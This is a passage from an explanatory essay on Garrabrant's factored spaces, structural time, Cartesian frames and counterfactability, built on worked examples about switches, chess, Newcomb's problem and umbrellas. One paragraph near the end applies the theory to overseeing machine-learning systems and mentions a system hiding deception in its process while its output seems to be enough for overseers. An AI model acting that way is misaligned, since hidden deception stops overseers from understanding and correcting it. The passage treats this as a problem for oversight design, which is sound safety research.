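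Christiano agreed that "causal" wasn't quite the right word, but defended the order. If Alice could ever misread an envelope, her knowledge would include a factor of its own and would no longer come strictly before Bob's. If she couldn't, the only way to change what she knows would be to change what is in the envelopes. Christiano thought an imagined direct change to Alice's mind should count only if it could really happen, in which case it belongs in the model. Garrabrant endorsed this view, at least provisionally, and said it pointed to what seemed to him the largest disagreement between his theory of time and Pearl's.

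The disagreement matters when someone tampers with a copy, as it did for the two calculators. If the observer records an indicator light that always shows the top switch's position, the table is the same and the indicator comes before the lamp, but covering the indicator won't affect the lamp.

When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, Garrabrant wrote, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He suggested that reasoners are more likely to know X without knowing Y than the reverse, because learning Y tends to involve learning enough to determine X. He also suggested that anything useless for learning about Y is useless for learning about X. Finally, he suggested that if someone drew a causal graph that contained both variables and had no deterministic relationships or accidental independences, it would have a path from X to Y. This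 last suggestion is the closest to an ordinary causal claim, but such a graph may not exist.

### Trials and computation

Establishing an independence takes many observations, as it did for the slightly biased coins. If the lamp were lit 88% of the time when the top switch is down, instead of 90%, X and V would be dependent and the proof wouldn't apply. An observer with 1,000 observations probably wouldn't notice the difference. The problem is worse for thoroughly mixed systems, such as a gas left to settle, where almost everything looks independent of everything else. Garrabrant agreed with cousin_it that these systems could produce false positives, though the independences would be only approximate.

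The inference also depends on how the data reach the observer. If someone throws away all the green 1s before the observer sees the symbols, colour and number become dependent. Garrabrant suggests allowing models in which some states produce no observation, but this weakens the conclusions.

A player who faces a predictor once has no record of repeated trials, but the rules could come from the player's own probabilities. Garrabrant had hoped to do this for mathematical facts with logical induction, a 2016 algorithm by him and four colleagues that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This could help when a player and a predictor run the same program. But a reasoner who knows nothing about two unrelated statements may give each of the four combinations of true and false a probability of about 1/4, which is the distribution the theory can't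 handle.

Garrabrant leaves open whether it is decidable which orders follow from perfect data, meaning that some program would answer every case correctly in a finite time. A program could search through ever larger models for one that obeyed the rules but not the order. Finding one would show that the order doesn't follow, but if the program never found one, it could search forever. A second program could look for proofs like the one for the lamp, but Garrabrant doesn't show that every valid order has such a proof.

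For any number of observations, histories can overlap in only finitely many patterns, so checking models up to some maximum size must be enough. Garrabrant pointed out in the comments that the first program could stop at this maximum if someone found a way to compute it. The program could still be far too slow. Even for three bits, a complete set of rules would cover about 71 billion combinations of two variables and a third to condition on.

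Many datasets may also contain no useful independences. This is likely if the observations are a small and arbitrary summary of a large factored space. Garrabrant suggests using the probabilities directly then. Four factors with two values each have only four adjustable probabilities, but a distribution over eight observations has seven. A model with these factors can therefore produce only a small subset of the possible distributions, so the data can be evidence against it even if no two variables are independent.

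Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in data such as the pixels of an image, where the causal variables are functions of the pixels and could be the positions of objects. Even a three-by-three black-and-white image has 512 possible states, which can be partitioned in far too many ways for any computer to list. A practical algorithm would have to find the useful partitions without checking them all.

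## Removing loops by separating coarse from refined variables

Garrabrant developed his theory largely to remove causal loops from decision problems. In *Saving Time*, an essay published days before he presented the theory in 2021, he describes an agent as a mechanism through which the future affects the past. People choose an action because of the consequences they imagine, so in one sense the consequences cause the action. The action also causes the consequences, which makes a loop.

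He argues that the loop comes from treating a forecast and the event it forecasts as a single variable. He removes it by using two variables, a coarse forecast and a refined outcome. The forecast comes before the choice, which comes before the outcome.

### The trouble with arrows

A coarse variable is a function of the refined one, so a causal graph would normally have an arrow from the outcome (refined) to the forecast (coarse). This arrow creates a loop, because the forecast influences the choice and the choice influences the outcome.

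A modeller could leave the arrow out. Garrabrant objects that somebody could then add a second copy of the forecast as a summary of the outcome:

Forecast → choice → outcome → copy of the forecast

The two copies always agree, so the extra node adds no information. But one copy comes before the choice and the other comes after the outcome, and the modeller is free to swap them. Garrabrant told AXRP that if he had to use a graph, he would join the forecast and the outcome with an undirected line, to show a logical connection instead of a causal one. He prefers not to use graphs. In a factored space, the two copies are the same partition, so they have one history and one place in the order.

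### A chess game with three factors

To separate the variables in the chess loop, suppose White guesses only which side of the board Black will reply on, the kingside or the queenside. The game has three factors:

1. Black's plan, which is to play on the kingside or the queenside
2. White's style, which is defensive or aggressive
3. Black's preference for knights or bishops

White always guesses the side correctly. A defensive White moves on that side, and an aggressive White moves on the other. Black then replies on the planned side, using a pawn if White moved on the other side and the preferred piece if not. If Black plans to play on the kingside, there are four possible states:

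| White's style | Black's preference | Guess (M) | White's move (A) | Black's reply (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Knight | Kingside | Kingside | Kingside knight |
| Defensive | Bishop | Kingside | Kingside | Kingside bishop |
| Aggressive | Knight | Kingside | Queenside | Kingside pawn |
| Aggressive | Bishop | Kingside | Queenside | Kingside pawn |

Swapping the two sides gives the other four states. The histories are:

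- h(M) = {plan}
- h(A) = {plan, style}
- h(W) = {plan, style, preference}

Each history contains the previous one plus one more factor, so the guess comes strictly before the move, and the move strictly before the reply. The guess is also a function of the reply, because anyone who sees the reply knows which side it was on. A variable can therefore be a function of another variable and still come before it.

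Garrabrant proves that a coarse variable is never later than a refined version of it. If M is a function of W, any factors that determine W also determine M, so h(W) contains h(M). M is strictly earlier only if W depends on at least one factor that M doesn't. Otherwise the two are simultaneous, as with the XOR of two coin flips and the full pair of results.

This theorem doesn't prove that every loop of prediction can be removed in the same way. Garrabrant lists that idea among his speculations about future work, and claims only that the theory might provide the tools to do it.

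### What a forecast can cover

The history of White's guess doesn't include White's style, so changing the style never changes the side that Black replies on. The method works here because White forecasts only a part of the outcome that the rest of White's decision can't affect. The guess doesn't include which piece Black would use in response to each move. White can know that too, but it would be knowledge of the rule that connects moves to replies, which is the same in every state.

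A forecast can also cover part of the person's own choice. Someone who has decided to drive to work but hasn't chosen a route can already forecast that they will arrive by car. The decision to drive uses one factor, the choice of route adds a second, and the details of the journey add a third. The forecast is a coarse version of the whole journey. It comes before the choice of route but not before the decision to drive.

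If White sometimes misjudges Black's plan, the error is a fourth factor. The guess is then no longer derived from the reply, but the order stays the same. A wrong guess can change White's move, which can change the piece Black uses, so the error belongs to the histories of the guess, the move and the reply.

An ordinary causal graph can also represent this version of the game without a loop. Black's plan influences the guess and the reply, the guess influences the move, and the move influences the reply. The modeller has to think of including Black's plan, but this is also true of the factored space, where the plan is one of the factors. The factored space has an advantage when the guess is always right, because it treats the guess and the side of the reply as the same variable.

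### One choice behind the prediction and the act

MIRI's essay discusses using two orders for Newcomb's problem, one from the point of view of physics and one from the agent's. Garrabrant thinks this is right but not enough to resolve every loop.

If the predictor is perfect, a factored space can represent the view Garrabrant gave AXRP, that one choice lies behind both the contents of the boxes and the act. The space could have three factors. One is the player's choice, one is whether the predictor uses new or old banknotes, and one is which hand the player uses. The histories are:

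| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Abstract choice, and the prediction of it | {choice} |
| Contents of the boxes | {choice, banknotes} |
| Physical act of taking the boxes | {choice, hand} |

In structural time, the abstract choice comes strictly before both the contents of the boxes and the physical act. Neither of those comes before the other, although the predictor fills the boxes before the act in clock time. This order doesn't by itself settle which boxes to take, because it leaves out the payoffs.

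The modeller chooses what to call the first factor. The modeller could instead call it the state of the player's brain the day before, if the predictor scanned the brain then and that state later produced the act. The histories would be the same, so we can't tell from them whether the player controls this factor.

If the prediction is sometimes wrong, the order of choice and prediction depends on where the errors come from. Suppose the predictor misreads 10% of players at random. The prediction then depends on the choice and the predictor's error, so the choice comes strictly before the prediction. Suppose instead that the predictor always reads the player's intention correctly, but 10% of players change their minds at the last moment. The choice then depends on the intention and the change of mind, so the prediction comes strictly before the choice.

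Garrabrant's method for inferring time can distinguish these two cases, as it did for the lamp and its switches. Errors by the predictor are independent of the choice, whereas last-minute changes of mind are independent of the prediction. If exactly half the players take one box, both independences hold, so the method fails.

### Predictions that the player can see

The loop is harder to remove if the player can simulate the predictor and see the forecast before acting. Garrabrant gave two reasons on AXRP why such a forecast must leave something out: the player could act against it, and it has to fit inside the player's own computation. If that computation has a million steps, it can't write out a complete record of them and still have steps left to respond to the record. A compressed record might fit, but the player could still act against it.

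He concludes that the player can see only some abstract facts about the computation, and that the full computation is a more refined version of those facts. The abstract facts can then come earlier than the full computation.

Leaving out detail doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a screen shows the player only which hand they will use, not which boxes they will take. If the player complies, the forecast comes before the complete act and is a coarse version of it. But a player who always uses the other hand makes the forecast wrong. A player who can respond freely can falsify any visible forecast that has at least two possible values, so the forecast must leave out everything the player would change after seeing it. If the player is contrary enough, only trivial forecasts remain, such as that they will take at least one box.

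### Two players who predict each other exactly

Suppose two players each act on a perfect prediction of the other's action, so that A = f(B) and B = g(A). Each variable determines the other, so they are the same partition and have the same history. No coarse version of either variable can therefore come before the other.

If each player has two options, 0 and 1, each has four possible rules: always play 0, always play 1, copy the other player or do the opposite. This gives 16 combinations:

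| Rules | Combinations | Consistent pairs of acts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one player ignores the other | 12 | One |
| Both copy, or both do the opposite | 2 | Two |
| One copies and the other does the opposite | 2 | None |

A factored space for a particular combination of rules contains only the consistent pairs of acts as its states.

If only one pair of acts is consistent, the space has a single state. Under Garrabrant's definition, a set with one element has no factors, so both acts are constants with empty histories. The model shows which acts the players choose, but not how they arrived at them.

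When there are two consistent pairs, the space has one factor with two values, and this factor is the history of both acts. The two values can have any probabilities.

**If there are no consistent pairs,** the set of states is empty, so no probability distribution on it exists. Garrabrant's definition still gives the empty set a factorization, with one factor that has no parts. The empty set's only partition has an empty history, as a constant does. The histories of the acts therefore can't distinguish a game with no solution from a game with one solution.

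A modeller can thus use the theory to identify which acts are consistent, but not to choose between them or supply a solution where none exists. If they need a solution, they have to add something, as in the fixed-point methods that solve a loop instead of removing it.

Including all 16 combinations in one factored space also prevents A from being a variable. Garrabrant and colleagues' method for converting causal graphs into factored spaces requires an acyclic graph. If applied anyway to two players who respond to each other, it would produce four factors: what A does if B plays 0, what A does if B plays 1, and the same two for B. These factors have 16 combinations of values, one for each pair of rules. A variable must have exactly one value in each state, but A has exactly one in only 12 of the 16.

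Keeping only those 12 states doesn't help, because the players' rules would no longer be independent. If A's act depends on B's, then B's can't depend on A's. The original four factors therefore don't form a factorization of the remaining states.

Requiring consistency can also restrict things outside the loop. Suppose that Black, in the chess game, now always replies on the side White didn't move on. A defensive White moves where the reply is expected, so the guess is always wrong. An aggressive White moves on the other side, so the guess is always correct. The only consistent states therefore have an aggressive White. If White chose a style by tossing a coin before the game, the model would imply that the coin could never land on "defensive". A real coin sometimes would, and White would then guess wrong. The model excludes this outcome because it assumes perfect prediction.

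### Forecasts and later reports

Treating variables with the same information as identical removes the problem of swapped copies, but it also removes the distinction people normally make between a prediction and a later record. Suppose that after the chess game, a spectator writes down which side Black replied on. If the note is always accurate, it is the same variable as White's guess, so structural time places it before White's move even though the spectator wrote it after the game.

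In the comments on MIRI's transcript, cousin_it raised a similar objection. Suppose Bob looks inside ten ordinary envelopes and a special one that contains a random bit. Depending on this bit, he tells Alice what is in either the first three ordinary envelopes or the next three. Alice's knowledge depends on only seven of the eleven envelopes Bob has seen, so it comes strictly before his. Yet she learned it from him, and her knowledge can be worked out from his but not the reverse. To cousin_it, this looked like calculating a cause from its effect.

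Forgetting can also change the order. In another of cousin_it's examples, Alice looks inside three ordinary envelopes and a special one. She tells Bob what is in the ordinary envelopes, and he then opens seven more. Her knowledge isn't before his, because it includes the contents of the special envelope, which never affected him. But if she later forgets those contents, her remaining knowledge is before his, as if she had travelled back in time.

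Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he called the relation time rather than causality. He answered that Alice's knowledge after she forgets is a different, coarser variable than her knowledge before, and that a coarser variable can have a different place in the order. This makes the examples consistent with the theory, but structural time still can't show whether a coarse variable is a forecast or a later summary. That matters for a theory of agents because, of the two, only the forecast can guide a choice.

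Garrabrant and colleagues explain "before" without using a clock. They suppose that the values of the factors become known one at a time, in any order, and argue that if X is before Y, the value of X will always be determined no later than that of Y. But in the gas grill example, where the gas level comes strictly before the flame in structural time, if you first learn that nobody pressed the igniter, you know there is no flame before you know the gas level. The explanation works if a variable counts as determined only when every factor that could matter to it is known, even when the factors you already know are enough to settle its value.

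### Time that depends on conditions

Garrabrant also proposes a conditional version of structural time, in which X is before Y given an event E if h(X | E) is a subset of h(Y | E). These conditional histories are the same ones that define conditional structural independence.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dancing and a coin decides who leads. The leader chooses to step left or right, and the follower tries to do the same but sometimes slips. The factors are the coin, each dancer's choice and each dancer's possible slip.

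| What you know | History of Ann's step | History of Ben's step | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Coin, both choices, Ann's slip | Coin, both choices, Ben's slip | Neither is before the other |
| Ann leads | Ann's choice | Ann's choice, Ben's slip | Ann's step is strictly before Ben's |
| Ben leads | Ben's choice, Ann's slip | Ben's choice | Ben's step is strictly before Ann's |

A causal graph that covered both cases would need an arrow in each direction between the two steps, which would form a loop. The loop disappears once you know who leads. Garrabrant suggests that conditional time could remove some loops in this way, particularly where time seems to run in different directions under different assumptions. But this example never contains a real loop, because only one dancer follows the other at a time. If both dancers based each step on a perfect prediction of the other's, knowing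 who was supposed to lead wouldn't remove the loop.

Garrabrant considers it plausible, though not clear, that conditional time has an important philosophical meaning. He told AXRP he had "a vague hope" that it might help define agents as systems in which different notions of time disagree. For example, from a hungry person's point of view, the meal they will eat causes the drive to the shop, although the drive physically comes first.

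However, notions of time can disagree even without an agent. Suppose a machine tosses three coins and prints the result of the first if the third lands heads, and the result of the second otherwise. The first two results together come strictly before the printout, which depends on all three coins. But given that the third coin landed heads, the printout depends only on the first coin and comes strictly before the first two results together. Nothing in the machine plans or chooses, so such a disagreement isn't enough to identify an agent.

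### An order among mathematical facts

The two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. In MIRI's essay, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program actually runs. This would require an order among mathematical facts, and Garrabrant calls such an order logical causality.

Factored spaces don't supply this order if they include only logically possible states. A mathematical fact is the same in all such states, so it is a constant with an empty history, and all mathematical facts are therefore simultaneous. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the player and the predictor run the same deterministic program. The program has only one possible output, so the "choice" factor can't have two values.

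One remedy is to include states that are logically impossible but that a reasoner can't yet rule out. Before anyone has run the program, both outputs seem possible, so the choice can be a factor with two values. The reasoner also needs probabilities for these states, which logical induction could provide. Garrabrant and others initially considered combining those probabilities with Pearl's methods. Garrabrant now thinks that approach was bound to fail, because so many mathematical statements determine one another. He considers factored spaces much closer to working but still far from ready, partly because they have trouble with equally likely combinations.

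For the two programs, the factors could be whether a proof of cooperation exists and how each program searches for it. The existence of the proof would then come strictly before the details of each program's search, as Garrabrant wants. But if the programs search for long enough, each cooperates exactly when the proof exists. The proof's existence and the two decisions to cooperate are then one variable, which removes the loop that MIRI considers important. The factored space also does not determine whether that variable's value is "cooperate" or "defect", but Löb's theorem shows that the programs find the proof and cooperate.

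## Defining agents, subagents and observation from structure alone

Structural time cannot distinguish a forecast from a later report, and only a forecast can guide a choice. Distinguishing them requires some account of who is choosing and what they can see. Garrabrant has approached this twice without assuming beliefs, sensors or goals. His earlier theory, Cartesian frames, takes an agent's freedom to choose as given. He later rebuilt its main ideas inside factored spaces, where that freedom has to follow from the factors.

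### A table of options

A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world to each pair of options. If the agent's option is a and the environment's is e, the resulting world is a · e. You can draw a frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, uses the example of a person who can carry an umbrella. If they see the weather before leaving home, they have four options:

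| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Take it** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |
| **Leave it** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| **Take it only if it rains** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| **Take it only if it is dry** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |

Each row represents a whole decision rule rather than a single act. Garrabrant doesn't treat "take it" as more basic than "take it only if it rains". Similarly, logic alone gives no reason to prefer blue to grue.

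*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, states explicitly that the theory starts from the idea that an agent can freely choose from a set of actions. The table contains no probabilities or preferences, and nothing in it shows which row the agent will pick. It is also symmetric, in that swapping rows and columns gives another Cartesian frame, in which the weather is the "agent".

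### What the agent controls and observes

A property is a set of worlds, such as the two worlds where it rains. Garrabrant uses the table to define what an agent can do about a property:

- The agent can **ensure** it if every world in some row has the property.
- The agent can **prevent** it if no world in some row has the property.
- The agent **controls** it if they can both ensure and prevent it.

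The four worlds have 16 properties. The person with the umbrella can ensure nine of them but controls only four: having the umbrella, not having it, having it exactly when it rains, and having it exactly when it is dry. They can ensure that they stay dry by taking the umbrella, but they don't control whether they stay dry, because they can't prevent it on a day without rain.

An agent **observes** a property S if it can make its choice depend on S in any way its options allow. Formally, for any two options a₀ and a₁, there must be an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the resulting world has S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it doesn't. The person observes rain because combining the Rain entry from any row with the Dry entry from any other always gives a row of the table. The only other properties they observe are the absence of rain, the property that every world has and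 the property that none has.

Now suppose the person has to decide without seeing the weather, so only the rows "take it" and "leave it" remain. The person still controls whether they have the umbrella but no longer observes rain, because no row combines "take it" in the rain with "leave it" in the dry.

Nobody can observe a property that they control. To observe whether they have the umbrella, the person would need an option that matches "leave it" if they end up with the umbrella and "take it" if they don't. On a rainy day, ending up with it would mean not having it, and the reverse, which is the contradiction in the cautious White's equation. The general proof is the same:

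1. If the agent controls S, every world in some row has S, and no world in some other row does.
2. Choose any column. If the agent also observes S, some option must give the world from the row without S if the result has S, and the world from the row with S if it doesn't.
3. Both cases are contradictory, so no such option exists.

The proof works only if the table has at least one column. It also shows that if an agent observes a property, the column alone determines whether a world has that property. The column can determine a property that the agent doesn't observe, as in the example of the person who can't see the weather. Garrabrant proves the related result that if an agent can both observe and ensure a property, every world in the table has it.

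### Loops and time in a Cartesian frame

These definitions rule out mutual observation in all but trivial cases. Suppose Ann's options are the rows, Ben's are the columns, and each can play 0 or 1. If Ann observes what Ben plays, each column determines his play, and if Ben observes what Ann plays, each row determines hers. But if Ann observes Ben's play and can play either number, one of her rows must copy him. Her play in that row depends on his, so the row alone doesn't determine it. So they can't both observe each other unless one of them always plays the same number.

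The table cannot represent such a loop either, because the definition of a Cartesian frame puts exactly one world in each cell. If the rows and columns are rules for responding to the other player's act, a pair of rules with two consistent outcomes would need two worlds in one cell, and a pair with none would leave its cell empty.

An agent can't control what it observes, and Garrabrant took this as a hint that the theory captures time, with what an agent observes coming before what it controls. In chess, if White's options are plans for the whole game, White doesn't observe Black's first move, because White's own first move can't depend on it. If the modeller treats White's first move as part of the environment, the remaining agent does observe Black's first move but no longer controls White's. Repeating this gives a series of frames in which White controls less and observes more. Garrabrant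 later judged that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time, and that factored spaces capture it better.

An agent with only one option, such as a stone, observes every property, because taking that option whether or not the property holds is still the same option. An agent that can choose any world observes only the properties that are true in every world or in none. Garrabrant accepts these odd-sounding results because "observe" here means only that an agent can make its choice depend on a property.

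Observation also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If each world includes the decision rule the person used, all eight cells of the umbrella table are different. No row can then match one option when it rains and a different option when it doesn't, so the person no longer counts as observing rain, even though their eyesight hasn't changed.

### A team and one of its members

Game theory divides the world into players who don't overlap, so it can't easily describe a team and one of its members as agents in the same model. Cartesian frames describe both as agents by comparing tables.

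A morphism from a frame C to a frame D is a way to translate between them. It consists of a map g from C's agent options to D's and a map h from D's environment options back to C's. For every agent option a in C and environment option f in D, they must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

where · gives the worlds in C and ⋆ gives those in D. You get the same world whether you translate the environment's option and look it up in C, or translate the agent's option and look it up in D.

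The definition of a subagent uses a frame, written ⊥, in which the agent picks the world directly and the environment has a single option. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

A morphism from C to ⊥ picks out a column of C, because it fixes one option for the environment and sends each of the agent's options to the world that results. The definition therefore requires that, for every column of C, some morphism from C to D has a map h that sends a column of D to that column. Whatever situation C's agent might be in, its choice can be seen as a choice by D's agent, much as a member's choice can be seen as a choice by the team.

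Suppose Ann stands at the top switch of the staircase and Ben at the bottom one. The lamp is lit if the power is on and the switches are in different positions. The worlds record only whether the lamp is lit. This is the team's frame:

| | Power on | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Switches differ** | lit | dark |
| **Switches match** | dark | dark |

In Ann's frame, Ben is part of the environment:

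| | Ben up, power on | Ben down, power on | Ben up, power cut | Ben down, power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann up** | dark | lit | dark | dark |
| **Ann down** | lit | dark | dark | dark |

If Ben's switch is down, one morphism translates "Ann up" as "switches differ" and "Ann down" as "switches match". If his switch is up, a second morphism does the reverse. In both morphisms, h leaves the power unchanged and adds Ben's position. The two morphisms together cover all four columns of Ann's frame, so Ann is a subagent of the team.

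The team can guarantee that the lamp stays dark by matching the switches, but Ann alone can't. Morphisms always preserve guarantees, so there is no morphism from the team to Ann, and the team isn't a subagent of Ann.

The same definition covers an agent before and after a commitment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can go by the sea, on the highway or through the countryside. If she rules out the countryside, the driver with two options left is a subagent of her earlier self. They prove that every case of the definition combines two relationships, in which the larger agent gives up some options and the smaller one is a member of the team that remains.

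### Why the table wasn't basic enough

Garrabrant told AXRP that he finished this work dissatisfied. The theory treats the function from pairs of options to worlds as basic, but he thought it should be derived. He was especially bothered by the assumption that you can change the agent's option without changing the environment's, and vice versa. Trying to work out where that independence comes from led him to structural independence.

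In a factored space, two variables can serve as agent and environment if their histories share no factors. Every option for the agent can then occur with every option for the environment, because every combination of factor values is a possible state. If the two variables together determine the world, they form a Cartesian frame.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the theory in a newsletter, describes this as treating "agent" and "environment" as two features of the world. Conversely, any finite Cartesian frame whose agent and environment each have at least two options gives a factored space with two factors and a function from its states to worlds. This conversion loses only the label that marks one factor as the agent.

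The umbrella example needs three factors: the weather, what the person will do if it rains (the rain plan) and what they will do if it is dry (the dry plan). The decision rule has the history {rain plan, dry plan}, which doesn't overlap with {weather}, so the rule and the weather can label the rows and columns of a table. The act of taking the umbrella has all three factors in its history, so the act and the weather are not structurally independent, although all four combinations can occur.

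The independence of agent and environment now follows from a factorization, but somebody had to choose or infer that factorization. Cartesian frames allow more choices of agent and environment. For a staircase lamp that always has power, one frame can use the two switches as agent and environment, while another uses the top switch and the lamp. A factored space whose factors are the switches allows only the first frame. *Boundaries vs Frames* explains why someone might want the extra freedom. Any boundary around a group of objects gives a way to divide the possible states into an independent inside and outside, but some such divisions don't correspond to a boundary around objects.

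### Subagents in a factored space

Garrabrant suggested to Filan that the definition of a subagent becomes a case of screening off. Let C be the choice of the smaller agent, D the choice of the larger one, and W a variable for the parts of the world that matter. C is a subagent of D with respect to W if

C is structurally independent of W given D.

A morphism that has to pass through D resembles information that can reach the world only through D. Garrabrant's example is a team whose members talk on a private platform. If only the team's official output leaves the platform, then once you know that output, learning what one member said doesn't help you predict the world.

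For the staircase team, the factors are Ann's switch, Ben's switch and the power. C is Ann's switch, D is whether the switches differ, and W is whether the lamp is lit:

| What you know | History of Ann's switch | History of the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The switches differ | Ann's switch, Ben's switch | Power |
| The switches match | Ann's switch, Ben's switch | Empty |

The histories never overlap, so Ann is a subagent of the team. If W also recorded the position of Ann's switch, perhaps because a neighbour could see it through a window, the histories would overlap and Ann would not be a subagent. She would then affect the world in a way that bypasses the team's output.

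If you combine any two variables into one, the combination determines both, so it screens off each of them from everything. By this definition, each is a subagent of the combination.

### Embedded observation

Garrabrant also has a definition of observation for factored spaces. A is the agent's choice, E an event and W the parts of the world the agent cares about. A observes E with respect to W if it meets two conditions:

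1. A is structurally independent of whether E happens.
2. A is structurally independent of W, given that E doesn't happen.

An agent observes an event E in this sense if it can safely choose as if E will happen, whether or not E has happened. Its choice can't affect whether E happens, and if E doesn't happen, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about.

In the umbrella example, let W be the weather together with whether the person has the umbrella. The rain plan observes rain because it shares no factor with the weather and, on a dry day, W depends only on the dry plan. A person deciding what to do in the rain can therefore assume that it will rain. The complete decision rule doesn't observe rain in this sense, because it includes the dry plan, which affects W on a dry day.

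To cover the whole rule, Garrabrant extends the definition from events to variables. A observes a variable X if A is structurally independent of X and can be split into parts, one for each value of X, that together carry the same information as A. Each part must be structurally independent of W whenever X takes any value other than the one that part is for. The rain plan and the dry plan are such parts, so the whole rule observes the weather. In effect, the person is a team of two subagents, one for rainy days and one for dry days.

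A person who can't see the weather fails the test. In that case, the factors are the weather and the umbrella. The umbrella affects W on dry days, so the part responsible for rain can't depend on it. The umbrella also affects W on rainy days, so the part responsible for dry days can't depend on it either. Both parts would be constant, so together they couldn't make up a choice that varies.

The new definition is stricter than the one for Cartesian frames. Suppose the modeller replaces the two plans with a single factor that has four values, one for each row of the umbrella table. The table is unchanged, but the person no longer counts as observing the weather, because every non-constant part of the rule now depends on the same factor as the umbrella does on a dry day. Someone whose general caution influences both plans also fails to meet the definition, although they can plainly see the rain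 and act on it. Garrabrant suggests that an agent might assume structural independence to make a decision, even if it is only roughly true.

### Counterfactability

An agent that compares its options has to ask what would happen if it took each one. In 2022 Garrabrant introduced counterfactability, a condition for when such a question has a definite answer. An event E is counterfactable relative to W, which represents everything you care about, if every variable no later than E in structural time is structurally independent of W given E. In other words, E screens off its own history from W.

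When E meets this condition, you can work out what W would be if E happened. You start with the actual state and replace the factors in E's history with their values in a state where E happens, leaving the other factors alone. The resulting value of W doesn't depend on which state you copied from.

In the example of the staircase lamp with two switches and no power cuts, suppose E is the event "the lamp is lit". E is counterfactable relative to whether the lamp is lit, because E determines the answer. If W is the position of the top switch, E isn't counterfactable relative to W. The lamp could be lit with the top switch up and the bottom one down, or the other way round, so "Where would the top switch be if the lamp were lit?" has no single answer. The event "the top switch is up and the bottom one is down" is counterfactable relative to everything, because it fixes every factor in its history.

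Garrabrant compares an event like "the lamp is lit" to an image with fewer pixels than the screen, so there is no uniquely correct way to fill the screen. Setting the depth in Mooij's bath example was similarly ambiguous because it didn't specify how the change came about. Garrabrant proposes replacing E with a more specific event that is counterfactable and no later than E. Such an event always exists, because you can fix all the factors in E's history, but it is hard to choose which one to use.

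Ann's text about the biased coin, with its three factors, shows how much the choice matters. Let E be "Ann texts heads" and W the coin. E isn't counterfactable relative to W, because the coin belongs to E's history and could have landed either way. There are two familiar ways to make it more specific:

| Approach | More specific event | Chance that the coin landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | A full set of values for the coin and Ann's two responses, drawn at random according to their probabilities given E | 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66% |
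| Causal | Ann texts heads however the coin lands | 30% |

The evidential approach treats the text as evidence about the coin, as ordinary conditioning does. The causal approach corresponds to Pearl's intervention on the text, which does not change the coin. Garrabrant shows that if every option is a counterfactable event, the two approaches recommend the same choice. When they disagree, he thinks neither is right in general, and that the correct choice of event depends on how the agent decides.

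One difficulty is that real events have enormous histories. Almost anything on Earth could have influenced last night's snowstorm, so an event that fixed all the factors behind it would have to describe most of the planet. Garrabrant answers that histories become much smaller if you take earlier events as known, or if W leaves out most of the detail. He also suggests treating counterfactability as a matter of degree.

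Garrabrant applies the same idea to the oversight of machine-learning systems. Ideally, a system's output would screen off the process that produced it from everything its overseers care about, so that nothing important stayed hidden in the process. A commenter pointed out that a complete record of the computation would satisfy this condition without helping anyone see whether the system was being deceptive. Garrabrant agreed, and said the overseers' understanding of the output had to do the screening off.

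### Coins that count as agents

None of these definitions requires the variables to belong to anything like an agent. Ann's text about a coin toss screens off the coin from Ben's shout, so the coin is a subagent of the text with respect to the shout. An unrelated coin is also a subagent of the text in this sense, because it is independent of the shout whatever the text says.

The definition of a subagent is also symmetric in C and W. If Ann is a subagent of the staircase team with respect to the lamp, then the lamp is a subagent of the team with respect to Ann. The original definition for Cartesian frames wasn't symmetric, and Garrabrant conceded that the newer one may have lost something.

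Filan asked whether restricting which variables count as agents could break the symmetry. Garrabrant said it could, but that he had no good reason to want this. He aims partly to avoid deciding what counts as an agent, and he finds it useful that the definitions also apply to variables nobody would consider agents. This is a reasonable defence of the definitions as tools, but it also means that they describe relations an agent can have, such as observing something or belonging to a team, without identifying which parts of the world are agents. Shah likewise noted that most of the work of applying the theory to embedded agency remained.

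Garrabrant told Filan that factored spaces had left him more confused about how to define an agent. Nothing travels backwards in structural time, so he could no longer simply define an agent as a mechanism through which the future affects the past. He conjectures instead that agents are systems in which different notions of time conflict, such as structural time and its conditional version.

The umbrella example fits the conjecture:

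| What you know | History of the decision rule | History of taking the umbrella | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rain plan, dry plan | Rain plan, dry plan, weather | The rule is strictly before the act |
| It rains | Rain plan, dry plan | Rain plan | The act is strictly before the rule |

The coin-tossing machine prints the result of one of two coins, depending on a third. Apart from the names, its factored space is identical to that of the person deciding whether to take an umbrella. The third coin corresponds to the weather, the first two to the rain plan and the dry plan, and the printout to the umbrella. The first two coins even observe the third, by the definition of embedded observation. A definition that uses only the factors and the variables built from them therefore can't count the person as an agent without also counting the machine as one.

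This model doesn't represent the difference between them. If umbrellas stopped keeping off the rain, the person would leave theirs at home, whereas the coins would land the same way whatever anyone did with the printout. To represent this, a modeller has to add variables for what umbrellas do and for how the person arrives at a plan, then check whether changing one changes the other.

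## Treating decision rules as variables: mechanised causal graphs

A person deciding whether to take an umbrella and a machine that tosses coins can have identical factored spaces, even though only the person would adapt if umbrellas stopped working. Mechanised causal graphs represent this difference by adding a variable for how each thing works, so a modeller can ask whether changing how one thing works would change how another works.

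### Mechanism variables

A mechanised causal graph has two layers. The first is an ordinary causal graph of events, without loops. The second contains a mechanism variable for each event variable, which determines how that event variable responds to its causes. In the gas grill example, the flame's mechanism is the equation Flame = Gas level × Igniter, and fitting a weaker burner would change that equation. The mechanism of a variable with no causes in the graph is its probability distribution, and the mechanism of a choice is its decision rule.

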